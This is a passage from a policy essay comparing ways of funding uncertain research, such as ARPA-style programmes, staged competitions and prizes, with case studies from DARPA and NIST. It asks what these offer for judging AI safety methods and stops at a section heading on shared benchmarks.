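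Other governments and departments have found the model hard to copy. The Department of Homeland Security set up its own version, HSARPA, in 2002. According to one contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *A New Model for Philanthropy?*, former DARPA managers staffed it well, but the department never let it operate independently. Another contributor points out that the US military often buys what DARPA's researchers invent, and asks who will be the customer for other ARPAs.

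### Why the results are hard to evaluate

DARPA's admirers usually point to the internet, satellite navigation and stealth aircraft. These are impressive, but people chose them after they had succeeded, so they don't show how often DARPA's projects succeed. Azoulay and colleagues knew of only one pair of academic researchers who had ever received access to DARPA's internal archives. Historians also find it hard to say how soon someone else would have built a computer network without the agency's money.

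Rare successes make evaluation slow, even with complete records. Suppose one in 1,000 of a good agency's projects transforms an industry. ARPA-E had started 471 projects by the end of 2015. After that many projects, a good agency would still have a 62 per cent chance of having no such success, so a legislature could not tell it from a useless agency by checking whether any project had transformed an industry. Counting papers and patents is quicker, but it does not measure whether an industry has changed.

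ARPA-E has released far more data than DARPA, but a small group produced most of the analysis. Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the National Academies committee that assessed the agency, while Goldstein and Kearney were its consultants. Their access to internal records makes their work valuable, but it also means that the later papers and the committee's report do not independently confirm one another.

### Ordinary programmes, staged competitions and prizes

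An ordinary ARPA programme might give ten teams $3 million each, though many DARPA programmes fund fewer teams. Each team has its own milestones, so they can all succeed or all fail, and one team's good result does not oblige the manager to stop funding another. An ordinary programme is therefore not a tournament, although people often describe the ARPA model as one. Some managers do deliberately back rival technologies to see which works better.

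In a staged competition, the funder drops some entrants after every round even if they all did well. The US military used a version of this when it paid for competing prototypes before choosing the designs that became the F-22 and F-35 fighters. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) describes the general strategy as continuing two or more approaches until a clear choice is possible.

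In a prize challenge, entrants pay most of the costs, so the government spends nothing on failures beyond running the contest. But the government has to describe the winning result in advance, and capable teams without savings or a sponsor may be unable to enter. One agency can use several of these methods. For example, ARPA-E's founding law, *42 U.S.C. § 16538*, allows cash prizes as well as grants and contracts.

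ARPANET came from a contract with a team that one DARPA manager picked. Its success is evidence for trusting good managers, but it doesn't show whether the agency should have funded sixteen teams and dropped fifteen.

### How often ARPA-E ends projects

ARPA-E rejects most proposals and ends few funded projects early. Applicants had sent it 10,227 short concept papers by the end of 2015, and about 5 per cent led to an offer to negotiate an award. The National Academies counted 25 early terminations among 440 projects, or about 6 per cent. It described all 440 as completed, but elsewhere counted only 234 completed projects. If all 25 terminations were among those 234, the share was about 11 per cent. In 2014 the agency's acting director told Physics Today that 18 of 362 projects, or about 5 per cent, had ended early (*ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile*).

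Directors could have ended more projects. Each quarter they rate every project green if it is meeting its milestones, yellow if it has missed some but can recover, and red if it has missed a major one and may not recover. Seven per cent of these ratings were red. About 39 per cent of projects were rated red at least once, and directors let most of them continue. Of the projects rated red in one quarter, 29 per cent were yellow and 5 per cent green in the next. Ending every project at its first red rating would have cut many that later improved.

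They changed projects much more often than they ended them. At least 45 per cent of projects gained or lost a milestone, and the true share of projects changed is probably higher, because the agency's database did not record changes to a milestone's target or date. On average, a project's budget grew by $0.2 million and its timetable by half a year. If a team missed a target because the target was too ambitious, the director might lower it, while a team that succeeded easily might get a harder one. This makes sense for managing a project, but it means that teams with the same green rating may have met different standards, so the ratings would be a poor basis for ranking them.

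Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that directors responded more strongly to poor performance than to good performance when they changed projects. Projects that lost time or money were also less likely to produce short-term outputs than projects that ended up at a similar size without cuts. The directors may have correctly identified weak projects, or the cuts may have disrupted projects that would otherwise have done well. No study can settle this from ARPA-E's records alone, because an experiment would require continuing some projects that directors wanted to cut, and the agency did not do this.

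### The economics of parallel research

The economic case for funding rival approaches comes from military research in the 1950s, which the economist Richard Nelson studied at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) found that parallel projects were most clearly worthwhile when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which approach was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the complete system. RAND's summary of the paper adds that the early stages have to reduce the uncertainty substantially. Otherwise the funder pays for several prototypes and is no better informed when it has to choose.

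*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reworks an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each has a 40 per cent chance of proving to be a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design takes another $100 million and 50 months. With n prototypes, the chance that all are poor is 0.6ⁿ, so the expected cost in millions of dollars is 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ.

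With one prototype, the expected total cost is $90 million and the expected wait is 58 months. A second lowers the cost to $88 million and the wait to 50.8 months. A third raises the cost to $90.8 million but cuts the wait to 46.5 months. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are best, because a fourth would cost more than the time it saves is worth.

Scherer objected that Nelson had left out the option of trying designs one after another. The Air Force could build one prototype, continue with it if it was good, and otherwise start again, up to three in total. The expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the wait rises to 65.7 months. This plan beats building two prototypes at once only if a month's delay costs less than about $510,000. Parallel research is therefore partly a way to save time, and a government in no hurry can save money by learning from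 each attempt before paying for the next.

In Scherer's own calculations, the best number of projects rises with the value of success and falls as each project becomes more likely to succeed. Getting the total number right mattered much more than the schedule. In one example, each project had a 5 per cent chance of success, and the funder wanted at least a 95 per cent chance that one would succeed within six periods. The cheapest plan started 6 projects in the first period and then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping as soon as one succeeded. A staged competition does almost the reverse, starting with many projects and ending with few. Scherer's plan assumes that anyone can recognise a success and that a second success adds little value.

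### More entrants and less effort

Having more competitors can also change how hard people try. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied 9,661 software contests. Adding competitors reduced each one's incentive to work hard, because each was less likely to win, but it raised the chance that someone would find an exceptional solution. The loss of effort mattered more for the more predictable problems, where extra entrants made the results worse. For highly uncertain problems, the greater chance of an exceptional solution mattered more.

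Software contests are short and a computer can score the entries, so the numbers may not apply to three-year research projects. The loss of effort could be smaller if the funder pays entrants for their work in each round, since their pay wouldn't depend entirely on winning. It could also be larger, because a good researcher with a secure job may not want to leave it for a project with a one-in-sixteen chance of lasting beyond the first year.

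### Sequential halving

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem with slot machines. A gambler has a fixed number of pulls and wants to find the machine with the highest average payout. In sequential halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh described in 2013, the gambler divides the pulls equally among several rounds. In each round the gambler tries every remaining machine equally often and then drops the half that paid least.

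With 16 machines and 64 pulls, there are four rounds of 16 pulls. Each machine gets one pull in the first round, two when eight are left, four when four are left and eight when two are left. If single payouts have a standard deviation of σ, the average of k pulls has a standard error of σ/√k, so the average in the last round is nearly three times as precise as the single pull in the first. The gambler uses few pulls on obviously bad machines and saves most of them for close comparisons.

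This works because every pull is a fair sample of the same fixed payout. Early research results often don't work that way. The first £100,000 of a project might pay for equipment, hiring and a small pilot study, and the pilot might test an easier problem than the one the funder cares about. Repeating the pilot would make its result more precise but no more relevant. Machine-learning engineers have a related problem when they use the method to tune their systems. They train many versions briefly and continue with the best, but sometimes drop a version that would have learned slowly and finished ahead.

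### Three projects or sixteen?

Suppose the value of each project follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A funder has 48 units of money and wants to end up with one very good project.

Under plan A, the funder picks three projects at random, gives each 16 units and keeps the best, which has an expected value of 0.85. Under plan B, the funder gives 1 unit each to 16 projects, then 4 units each to the best four, then 16 units to the best one. Each round costs 16 units, so both plans cost 48 units in total.

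Although plan B drops 15 projects, it spends 27 units on them, less than the 32 that plan A spends on the two it does not keep. The winner gets 21 units under plan B and 16 under plan A. The danger in plan B is that the funder may drop the best project on weak evidence.

If the funder could see every project's true value, plan B would yield the best of 16, worth 1.77 on average. But the funder sees only an interim signal, such as a test score, whose correlation with final value is r. This estimate simplifies the two cuts to a single choice of the project with the highest signal. A project whose signal is s standard deviations above average has an expected value of r × s. The highest of 16 signals is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so plan B yields an expected 1.77r.

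| Correlation r between signal and final value | Expected value under plan B | Expected value under plan A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 1.41 | 0.85 |

Plan B therefore wins only if r exceeds 0.85/1.77, or about 0.48, at which point the signal explains about 23 per cent of the variation in final value. Peer review of NIH proposals seems to explain far less. Even the generous estimate for all applicants was about 4.4 per cent, a correlation of roughly 0.2. Results from months of work should predict better than a reviewer's opinion of a plan, but ARPA-E's records do not show how much better.

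Reviewers could also improve plan A, while plan B would gain little from their scores because it funds all 16 projects anyway. Suppose the funder ranks the projects by review scores that have a correlation of 0.2 with their value, then gives 16 units to each of the top three. The best of those three is worth about 1.10 on average, so plan B needs an r of about 0.62 to beat this version of plan A. In a separate case without reviewers, if plan B's larger field made every team try less hard and lowered each project's value by 0.2, plan B would need an r of about 0.59 to beat the original plan A.

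Using a single correlation for both cuts hides a difference between them. If the first cut were random, the best of the four survivors would be worth 1.03, and plan B would still beat plan A if the second cut had a correlation above about 0.82. If the second cut were random instead, the first would need a correlation of about 0.70. A funder with poor early evidence might therefore do better to eliminate fewer projects in the first cut and spend more before the second.

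### When nobody can see the final value accurately

Plan A assumes the funder can identify the best of the three finished projects. If the funder must rely on a final signal with correlation q, plan A yields only 0.85q, and plan B needs an r above 0.48q to beat it. If q is 0.5, for example, the break-even r falls to 0.24.

Uncertainty about final results thus makes cutting look comparatively better, because waiting for those results is less useful, but it makes both plans worse. With r at 0.3 and q at 0.5, plan B yields 0.53 and plan A 0.42, while the best of the 16 projects is worth 1.77. A funder in this position might gain more by spending part of the 48 units on a better test than by choosing between the plans.

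The funder also has no way to find out what r is. An energy agency can eventually compare its early ratings of batteries with the batteries people buy. But if researchers can't measure how much a safety method would help with a much more powerful AI system, nobody can check whether the interim scores predicted it. The funder could run plan B for twenty years using scores that predict nothing and still get a convincing winner every time.

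### When projects share a mistaken assumption

Sixteen projects offer less variety if they all depend on one idea. Suppose half of the variance in value comes from whether a shared assumption is true and the other half from differences between the projects. Choosing the best project helps only with the second half, so both plans' gains are multiplied by √0.5, or about 0.71. Plan A then yields 0.60, and plan B with a perfect signal yields 1.25. The break-even correlation does not change, provided r measures the signal's correlation with the differences between projects. But if the assumption is false, even the best of the 16 projects may be bad.

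The funder could recruit eight projects that make the assumption and eight that reject it, and compare projects only within each group until there is evidence about the assumption. With a perfect signal, the best of eight is worth 1.42, compared with 1.77 for the best of 16. That loss is modest given the protection against total failure, though the funder also has to support two finalists for longer. Ranking all 16 projects together could remove this protection in the first round, especially if the judges all came from one school of thought.

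The test itself may also be misleading. Suppose the interim score has a correlation of 0.7 with final value if methods that work on today's AI systems also work on stronger ones, and no correlation otherwise. If plan A's funder can still see true values at the end, plan B is better only if the chance that the methods carry over is more than about 68 per cent. If the correlation is −0.3 when the methods don't carry over, so that the test favours worse projects, the threshold rises to about 78 per cent. Researchers who disagree about whether methods carry over can therefore disagree about which plan is better, even if they accept every test score.

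### When good ideas start slowly

The American atomic bomb project shows how unreliable early rankings can be. Officials initially backed five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected in 1942 to cost about $100 million. Scherer notes that the methods' ranking by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was among the favourites. It proved too difficult, and officials cancelled its production plant in November 1942, but it later became the preferred method for poorer countries. Cancelling it may still have been right for a government that needed a bomb quickly, since the other four methods reached production.

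The bell-curve example can hide this problem, because a signal that works well for most projects may fail for an unusual one. Suppose one of the 16 projects is much more valuable than the rest, but its value takes a long time to show. Plan A has a 3 in 16 chance of picking it, or about 19 per cent, and then funds it for long enough for its value to show. Under plan B it has to survive two cuts. If the early results reveal nothing about its value, it has a one in four chance of surviving each cut and about a 6 per cent chance of surviving both. To match plan A, it would need about a 43 per cent chance of surviving each cut. If its early results look worse than average, its chance of surviving both falls below 6 per cent.

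The economist Gustavo Manso, whose research on incentives the National Academies cite, reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that strict termination rules can work for improving something familiar, but that exploring something new requires tolerance of early failure and a long time horizon. A team that expects a cut after six months will choose work that looks good by then. The funder could delay the first cut or reserve places for projects that say in advance that they will be slow. Reserved places would give weak teams a reason to call themselves slow, so the funder would still need some evidence of progress, such as a solution to the first of several known obstacles.

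### When one project could be worth more than all the others

Research produces extreme successes more often than a bell curve would imply. Suppose that every project is worth at least 1 and has a 1/x² chance of being worth more than x. The average project is then worth 2, and one in 100 is worth more than 10. On average, the best of three projects is worth 3.2 and the best of 16 is worth 7.15.

Correlation is not defined for this distribution, because its variance is infinite. So suppose instead that the interim signal identifies the best of the 16 with probability w, and that the funder otherwise chooses at random. Plan B then yields 7.15w + 2(1 − w), which beats plan A's 3.2 if w is above about 0.23. With the bell curve, w would have to be above about 0.48. A heavy tail (a greater chance of extreme values) can thus halve the accuracy that plan B requires. Scherer's calculations with similarly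 uneven values also favour many attempts when each one is cheap.

Plan B's advantage depends on recognising an exceptional project, and ordinary milestones may not be enough for that. Suppose the interim test passes exactly the better half of all possible projects, without error, and the funder chooses at random among those that pass. Plan B then yields only 2.83, less than plan A's 3.2, because a project worth 30 and a project worth 1.5 both pass and the funder has no reason to prefer the first. For plan B to work, the interim test has to be hard enough that merely good projects fail it, or the funder needs someone who can tell which of the passing projects might be extraordinary.

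## What have staged government competitions produced?

DARPA has raced driverless vehicles across a desert, set software to hunt for planted security flaws, and hired experts to check companies' plans for quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose new encryption methods after inviting anyone to try to break the candidates. Both agencies admitted many teams and tested them in stages. The tests differed greatly in how well a good result predicted whether the technology would work in practice.

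### Driverless vehicles

Congress wanted a third of the US military's ground combat vehicles to operate without a crew by 2015. US law allowed DARPA to award prizes of up to $10 million, according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004). The agency offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest along a desert route of about 150 miles from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada.

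More than 100 teams applied. DARPA tested 21 of them on a mile-long obstacle course, and 15 qualified for the race on 13 March 2004. DARPA's *Grand Challenge*, a short history of the contest, records that no vehicle finished and nobody won the prize. The best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered about 7 miles.

A funder who used that distance to decide which teams to keep would have cut them all. DARPA doubled the prize and held another race in October 2005. R&D World's *It's Not a Mirage* reports that 195 teams applied and that officials chose 43 semi-finalists through site visits and other checks. Of the 23 vehicles that reached the final, five completed the 132-mile course and 22 beat the best distance of 2004. Stanford University's car won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. Its software used lasers to find smooth ground nearby, then learned to recognise similar ground further ahead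 in camera images.

The almost total failure of March 2004 came nineteen months before success. The early result accurately measured how ready the vehicles were at the time, but gave little indication of how fast the teams were improving. DARPA's site visits had the same weakness. Princeton University's *2005 Grand Challenge* describes how the university's car failed to avoid several dustbins in May 2005 and was not selected. Officials thought it promising enough for a second visit in late August, when it performed flawlessly. DARPA (2014) explained that it planned three events for its later Robotics Challenge so that teams could apply the lessons of one event to the next.

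In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base in California. The vehicles had to drive about 60 miles while obeying traffic rules and dealing with other moving cars. DARPA gave 11 teams up to $1 million each in advance, so it no longer relied on prizes alone. It admitted 35 of the 89 applicants to the qualifying event and 11 to the final, which six finished. A team from Carnegie Mellon and General Motors won $2 million.

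The races' effects are harder to establish. Their programme manager, Ron Kurjanowicz, said they had created a community of innovators who did not usually work on defence, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Five robots finish DARPA racecourse*. He had an interest in saying so, but later hiring supports his claim. Google began its driverless car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, and recruited Chris Urmson from Carnegie Mellon's. However, DARPA had already funded driverless vehicles in the 1980s, and Carnegie Mellon had worked on them ever since. The races probably sped up the technology's development, but there is no way to tell by how many years.

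Useful products took much longer than the contests. The military missed its 2015 target. Google's project became the company Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the general public near Phoenix in October 2020, 15 years after Stanford's win.

Safety explains part of the delay. The United States has roughly one road death for every 100 million miles driven. A company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its driverless cars do no worse. The six finishers of 2007 drove about 360 miles between them, which was enough to show that the cars could drive through a town but far too little to show how rarely they would kill someone.

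### The AI Cyber Challenge

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. A similar DARPA contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, ran from 2014 to 2016 but used software written for the event. The newer contest used real programs written in C and Java, and entrants could use large language models.

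*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the contest using the teams' code and the organisers' records. It counts 42 entrants before the semi-final of August 2024, while CyberScoop gives 90, perhaps because many teams registered but never competed. Seven teams advanced to the final and received $2 million each (DARPA, 2024).

In the final, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the programs, most of them invented but modelled on past ones. A system could prove it had found a flaw by supplying an input that made the program crash or misbehave. Such a proof earned up to two points and a working repair up to six, because a repair saves a developer more time. Submissions earned fewer points as the deadline approached, and teams lost points if too many of their submissions were wrong.

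Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Early press reports give lower percentages because DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it. At the semi-final, the systems had found 37 per cent and repaired 25 per cent. They had clearly improved, but the organisers had also changed the tasks and the rules, so the figures from the two rounds are not strictly comparable.

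The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, along with 11 repairs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, 12 of them repaired. These discoveries are the best evidence that the systems could do more than recognise flaws the organisers had planted. The share of real flaws they missed is unknown because nobody knows how many the programs contained.

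Each successful task, such as a proof or a repair, cost about $152 on average. This covers only computing and language models in the final round, on which the seven teams spent $359,000 in total, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. It is a fair estimate of what it cost to run the finished systems, but it excludes the teams' development costs and the prizes and other awards, which came to $29.5 million, about 80 times the $359,000.

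The final ranking was a poor guide to whose methods were best. Team Atlanta, led by researchers at Georgia Tech, scored 392.8 points to 219.4 for the runner-up, the New York security firm Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps in score to reliability. Two strong systems largely stopped scoring partway through the final, probably because one program needed about a terabyte of disk space. The last-placed system ran out of memory early. Another team did well at finding flaws but lost most of its points for repairs because of a bug in the code that submitted them.

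Accuracy also mattered. Before DARPA released the data, Trail of Bits (2025) correctly guessed that penalties for wrong patches had decided second place. Theori, which came third, would have finished ahead of the second-placed team without its 16.3-point penalty.

Many of the planted flaws could be found without new methods. In laboratory conditions, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 using only fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program varied inputs until one makes it fail. They think a system that applied standard methods reliably could have finished in the top three. But six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing missed, and language models seem to account for most of that advantage. Several of the researchers belonged to Team Atlanta, which won the competition, so they have an interest in its reputation. Their emphasis on reliability is more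 credible as a result, because it makes the team's win look less technically impressive.

Automatic checks also passed repairs that were wrong. When Zhang and colleagues tried two general-purpose repair agents on the planted flaws, human reviewers rejected 38 and 46 per cent of the patches that had passed every automatic test. Even the two leading teams had error rates of 16 and 21 per cent. A typical bad patch limited how many times an endless loop could repeat but did not correct the mistake that caused it.

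### What happened to the winning software

All seven finalists published their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that more than half a year later the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. The teams had written them for a cloud service that the organisers had since shut down, and Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, adapted that system to run elsewhere and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight projects.

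The people were easier to transfer than the code. Microsoft hired several members of Team Atlanta and built a scanner, codenamed MDASH, around lessons from the contest, according to its *Defense at AI speed* (2026). *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Microsoft owns GitHub, so neither account is independent, but they show a company using the winners' skills within about a year of the final.

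Others reached similar results without the winners. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that one run of the company's system had found, confirmed and written patches for 948 flaws in the Linux operating system. The run cost $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 per flaw. If that account is accurate, one company found many times more real flaws than the contest did, within 15 months of it. Stronger language models presumably explain much of the difference, and OpenAI might have built its system without DARPA's contest.

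DARPA does deserve credit for giving weight to repairs. By mid-2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, which had fixed only 97, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Volunteers have trouble keeping up with the reports. A contest that rewarded only discovery would have produced systems that made this problem worse.

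### Post-quantum cryptography

Most secure internet traffic relies on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the main methods in use. Nobody has built one that large, but an eavesdropper could record messages now and decrypt them later. In December 2016 NIST asked for replacements that ordinary computers could run and quantum computers could not break.

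Teams from around the world sent 82 proposals, and NIST accepted 69 as complete. It published the designs and invited anyone to attack them. NIST also compared their speed and key size, but a serious attack could rule out even a fast design. NIST cut the field to 26 in January 2019 and to 15 in July 2020. In July 2022 it picked four for standardisation and kept another four for further study.

One of the four it kept was SIKE, which had unusually small keys. Two people using SIKE each took a secret walk through a vast network of mathematical objects called elliptic curves, and published the curve where the walk ended. An eavesdropper who could reconstruct either walk could read their messages, and researchers believed that was too hard. But to arrive at the same key, the two people also had to publish how their walks had moved certain points on the starting curve.

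Within four weeks of NIST's announcement, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Belgian university KU Leuven combined this extra information with a theorem published in 1997 and recovered a key for the smallest version of SIKE. The attack took about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. Cryptographers had studied the idea behind SIKE since 2011, and one had shown in 2017 that the extra information was dangerous in some variants, but nobody had seen that it could be used to break SIKE itself.

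Rainbow, a digital signature method and one of NIST's seven leading candidates, had failed before SIKE. In February 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM broke its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. So at least two of the 15 methods still in the competition in July 2020 failed within about two years, after specialists had spent years attacking them. The sample is small, but it suggests that a substantial share of candidates have hidden flaws even after experts examine them closely.

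A failed attack is more reassuring when the attackers had a good chance of succeeding. Suppose a method has a 50 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw. If attackers would have a 30 per cent chance of finding such a flaw each year, five years without a break reduce the chance that the method is flawed to about 14 per cent. If the flaw depends on mathematics that few attackers know, and their chance of finding it is only 5 per cent a year, the method still has about a 44 per cent chance of being flawed after five years. SIKE seems to have been closer to the second case, so an official who considered only its years of survival would have been too confident in it.

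NIST did not approve SIKE in 2022, so no government standard depended on it when it failed. NIST also protected itself by choosing methods based on different kinds of mathematics. Three of the four winners rely on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), while the fourth, SPHINCS+, relies on hash functions, which are well tested. In March 2025 NIST added HQC, which uses a different branch of mathematics, as a backup for the lattice method that protects keys.

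NIST published the first three finished standards in August 2024, nearly eight years after its call. Adoption has been even slower. According to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported in October 2026 that none of 24 major agencies had fully prepared to switch.

### The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

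DARPA started the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in 2024 to find out whether anyone can, by 2033, build a "utility-scale" quantum computer, meaning one whose computations are worth more than it costs. No company has such a machine to test, so a government team examines each company's plan for building one.

In Stage A, which lasts six months, a company describes its machine and can receive up to $1 million. In Stage B, which lasts a year, it sets out a research plan, the main risks and the prototypes that would reduce them, and can receive up to $15 million. In Stage C, the government team checks whether the machine can be built as designed and would work as intended, and the company can receive up to $300 million. DARPA chose the first Stage A companies using written abstracts and daylong presentations to US quantum experts (DARPA, 2025).

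Companies build quantum computers from single atoms, particles of light or superconducting circuits, and a good result for one design may be irrelevant to another. Joe Altepeter, then the programme manager, said the different approaches need entirely different measures, according to TechTarget's *DARPA quantum computing benchmark test seeks 'utility scale'*. He thought most programmes study only one or two approaches because judging them all takes so much expertise. DARPA judges each company on its own merits instead of ranking unlike machines, so all of the companies could pass or none could.

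The expertise is expensive. One part of the evaluation team, a University of Maryland laboratory, has a contract worth up to $34.8 million over four and a half years, according to *UMD ARLIS Researchers Awarded $34.8M Research Contract* (University of Maryland, 2026). The contract also pays the laboratory to help a leading quantum company, unnamed in the announcement, find new uses for quantum computing. An evaluator who also works with the industry will probably understand it better, but may find it harder to deliver bad news.

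By 8 October 2026, DARPA had evaluated more than 20 organisations since the launch and listed 15 companies as active. Two were in Stage A, seven in Stage B and six in Stage C. Microsoft and PsiQuantum had reached Stage C through an earlier pilot programme, and Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ joined them in October. If all six received the maximum, Stage C would cost $1.8 billion. They may receive much less, since IonQ says most of its money depends on future budgets and decisions by DARPA.

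It is unclear how many companies DARPA has dropped. At least six of those it has evaluated were missing from the October list, but DARPA also removes a company that has finished one stage until it signs a contract for the next. A company can also disappear because a rival buys it, as IonQ bought Oxford Ionics in 2025. Counts of how many companies started differ too. TechTarget counted 15 in Stage A and three more in negotiation, while R&D World's *DARPA's quantum benchmarking push* gives 16. Eleven entered Stage B in November 2025, so between five and seven of the first group did not advance then. DARPA promoted four companies in October 2026 and seven were still in Stage B. Those also add up to eleven, so the totals give no sign that any company has failed that stage.

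A company that starts late can still join. In March 2026 DARPA reopened Stage A to organisations it had not yet funded. It was particularly interested in approaches it had not yet evaluated, according to *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026).

DARPA now thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, because different companies face different obstacles. DARPA could be right even if each company it funds will probably fail. If 15 companies had independent chances, each would need only about a 4.5 per cent chance of success for the odds of at least one success to reach 50 per cent. But if the companies share an obstacle, such as a lack of profitable problems for quantum computers to solve, their chances are not independent and the estimate is too high.

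### What the losers paid, and whether any were right

Carnegie Mellon's best vehicle finished about 11 minutes behind Stanford's in the 2005 race and won nothing. Nobody seems to have added up what the losing teams spent. If the 42 losing semi-finalists spent $100,000 each, they would have spent $4.2 million in total, more than twice the prize.

In the AI Cyber Challenge, even the last-placed finalist received $2 million. The main waste was duplicated work. Chin and colleagues found that all seven teams had separately built much of the same supporting software, such as tools to track spending on language models. A shared platform would have saved that effort and might have prevented some of the breakdowns that distorted the ranking.

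NIST paid its entrants no prize money, so universities and companies in effect subsidised the standards. Cryptographers have since used the mathematics that broke SIKE, a losing entry, to design faster digital signatures.

In the quantum programme, companies that leave the list may lose investors as well as government money. IonQ, whose shares trade in New York, told investors that its promotion to the next stage was a significant vote of confidence. Readers will assume that DARPA lacks confidence in a company it stops listing, although DARPA warns them not to.

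Some entrants that did badly at first turned out to have good ideas. David Hall, an engineer who ran the Californian loudspeaker company Velodyne, entered the desert races in 2004 and 2005 and finished neither. For the second race he built a spinning sensor that used 64 lasers to measure distances in every direction. He then sold it to other teams, and five of the six finishers in 2007 used it. A funder who judged Hall by his vehicle's results would have dropped the inventor of one of the contest's most useful devices. Because the races were public, his rivals could see the sensor and buy it.

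In 2020 NIST ranked SPHINCS+ as an alternate, below Rainbow and the other leading candidates, partly because its signatures are large and slow to produce. Two years later Rainbow had failed, and NIST chose SPHINCS+ as one of the winners. NIST could correct its ranking because it had kept the alternates in the competition.

The AI Cyber Challenge may have lost good entrants because of a scoring rule in its semi-final. A team could score for a repair only if its own system had first proved that the flaw existed. According to Zhang and colleagues, this disadvantaged teams that were good at repairs but poor at discovery. The organisers changed the rule for the final, after 35 of the 42 teams had been eliminated. Nobody appears to have tested the eliminated systems under the new rule. It is too early for any company that left the quantum programme to have proved DARPA wrong.

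### Which test most resembles AI safety?

| Programme | What entrants had to show | Who could check it | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles | A vehicle finished the course | Any spectator | How often it would cause a serious accident |
| AI Cyber Challenge | A system found and repaired planted flaws | The organisers, mostly by automatic tests | How many real flaws it missed |
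| Post-quantum cryptography | Nobody could break the method | Any cryptographer who tried | Whether a better attack existed |
| Quantum Benchmarking Initiative | A plan for a future machine was sound | Government experts with access to company data | Whether the company could carry it out |

The post-quantum competition is the closest match to AI safety. A cryptographer who proposes a new method and a researcher who proposes a way to control advanced AI both claim that something bad will not happen. No demonstration can prove such a claim, though one successful attack can refute it. Both also have to prepare for an adversary that does not yet exist, a large quantum computer for the cryptographer and a far more capable AI system for the researcher.

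But cryptographers know much more than AI safety researchers about the future systems they must defend against. Since the 1990s they have had a mathematical theory of what a quantum computer can do, so they can look for quantum attacks before anyone builds the machine. AI safety researchers have no comparable theory of what a much more capable AI system could do. They test their methods today with attacks from people and existing models, so a method may survive only because those attacks are too weak.

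Cryptographers also agree on what counts as a break. When Castryck and Decru recovered a SIKE key, other people could run their program and confirm the result the same day, and SIKE's own designers accepted it. AI safety researchers can agree that a model gave a forbidden answer in a test, but they often disagree about whether the failure is evidence of the danger they fear. An encryption method also stays the same until someone changes its specification, whereas developers retrain and replace AI models every few months. Five years of failed attacks on a safety method may therefore be weak evidence that it will work on the next model.

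The quantum programme shares a different problem with AI safety, since its experts must judge whether a design will work at a scale nobody has reached. But they can use accepted physics to estimate how many components a machine needs and how many errors it can tolerate. A company that claims success in 2033 will also have a machine that people can test, whereas a safety method that appears to work then may not have been exposed to the conditions in which it would fail.

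A government could still copy much of what NIST did. It could publish each safety method in full, pay people to attack it, and keep several methods that rest on different assumptions. Paying attackers would matter more than it did for NIST, because academic cryptographers already build careers on breaking each other's designs. Such a contest would identify methods that fail against today's attackers, and officials could check those failures without taking sides in the field's disputes. Officials would need other evidence before relying on the methods that survived, because a method can survive for years before someone breaks it, as SIKE did for eleven.

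## How have shared benchmarks helped uncertain fields, and where have they misled?

In the post-quantum contest, officials could see that an encryption method had failed even if they couldn't follow the mathematics. To track gradual progress, a funder needs a score that every team accepts. Researchers in speech recognition and protein science built such scores, which let outsiders follow progress in fields whose theories they could not judge. Other scores have been less reliable. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using a popular programming test after finding that AI models had seen some of the answers.

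### How the common task method works

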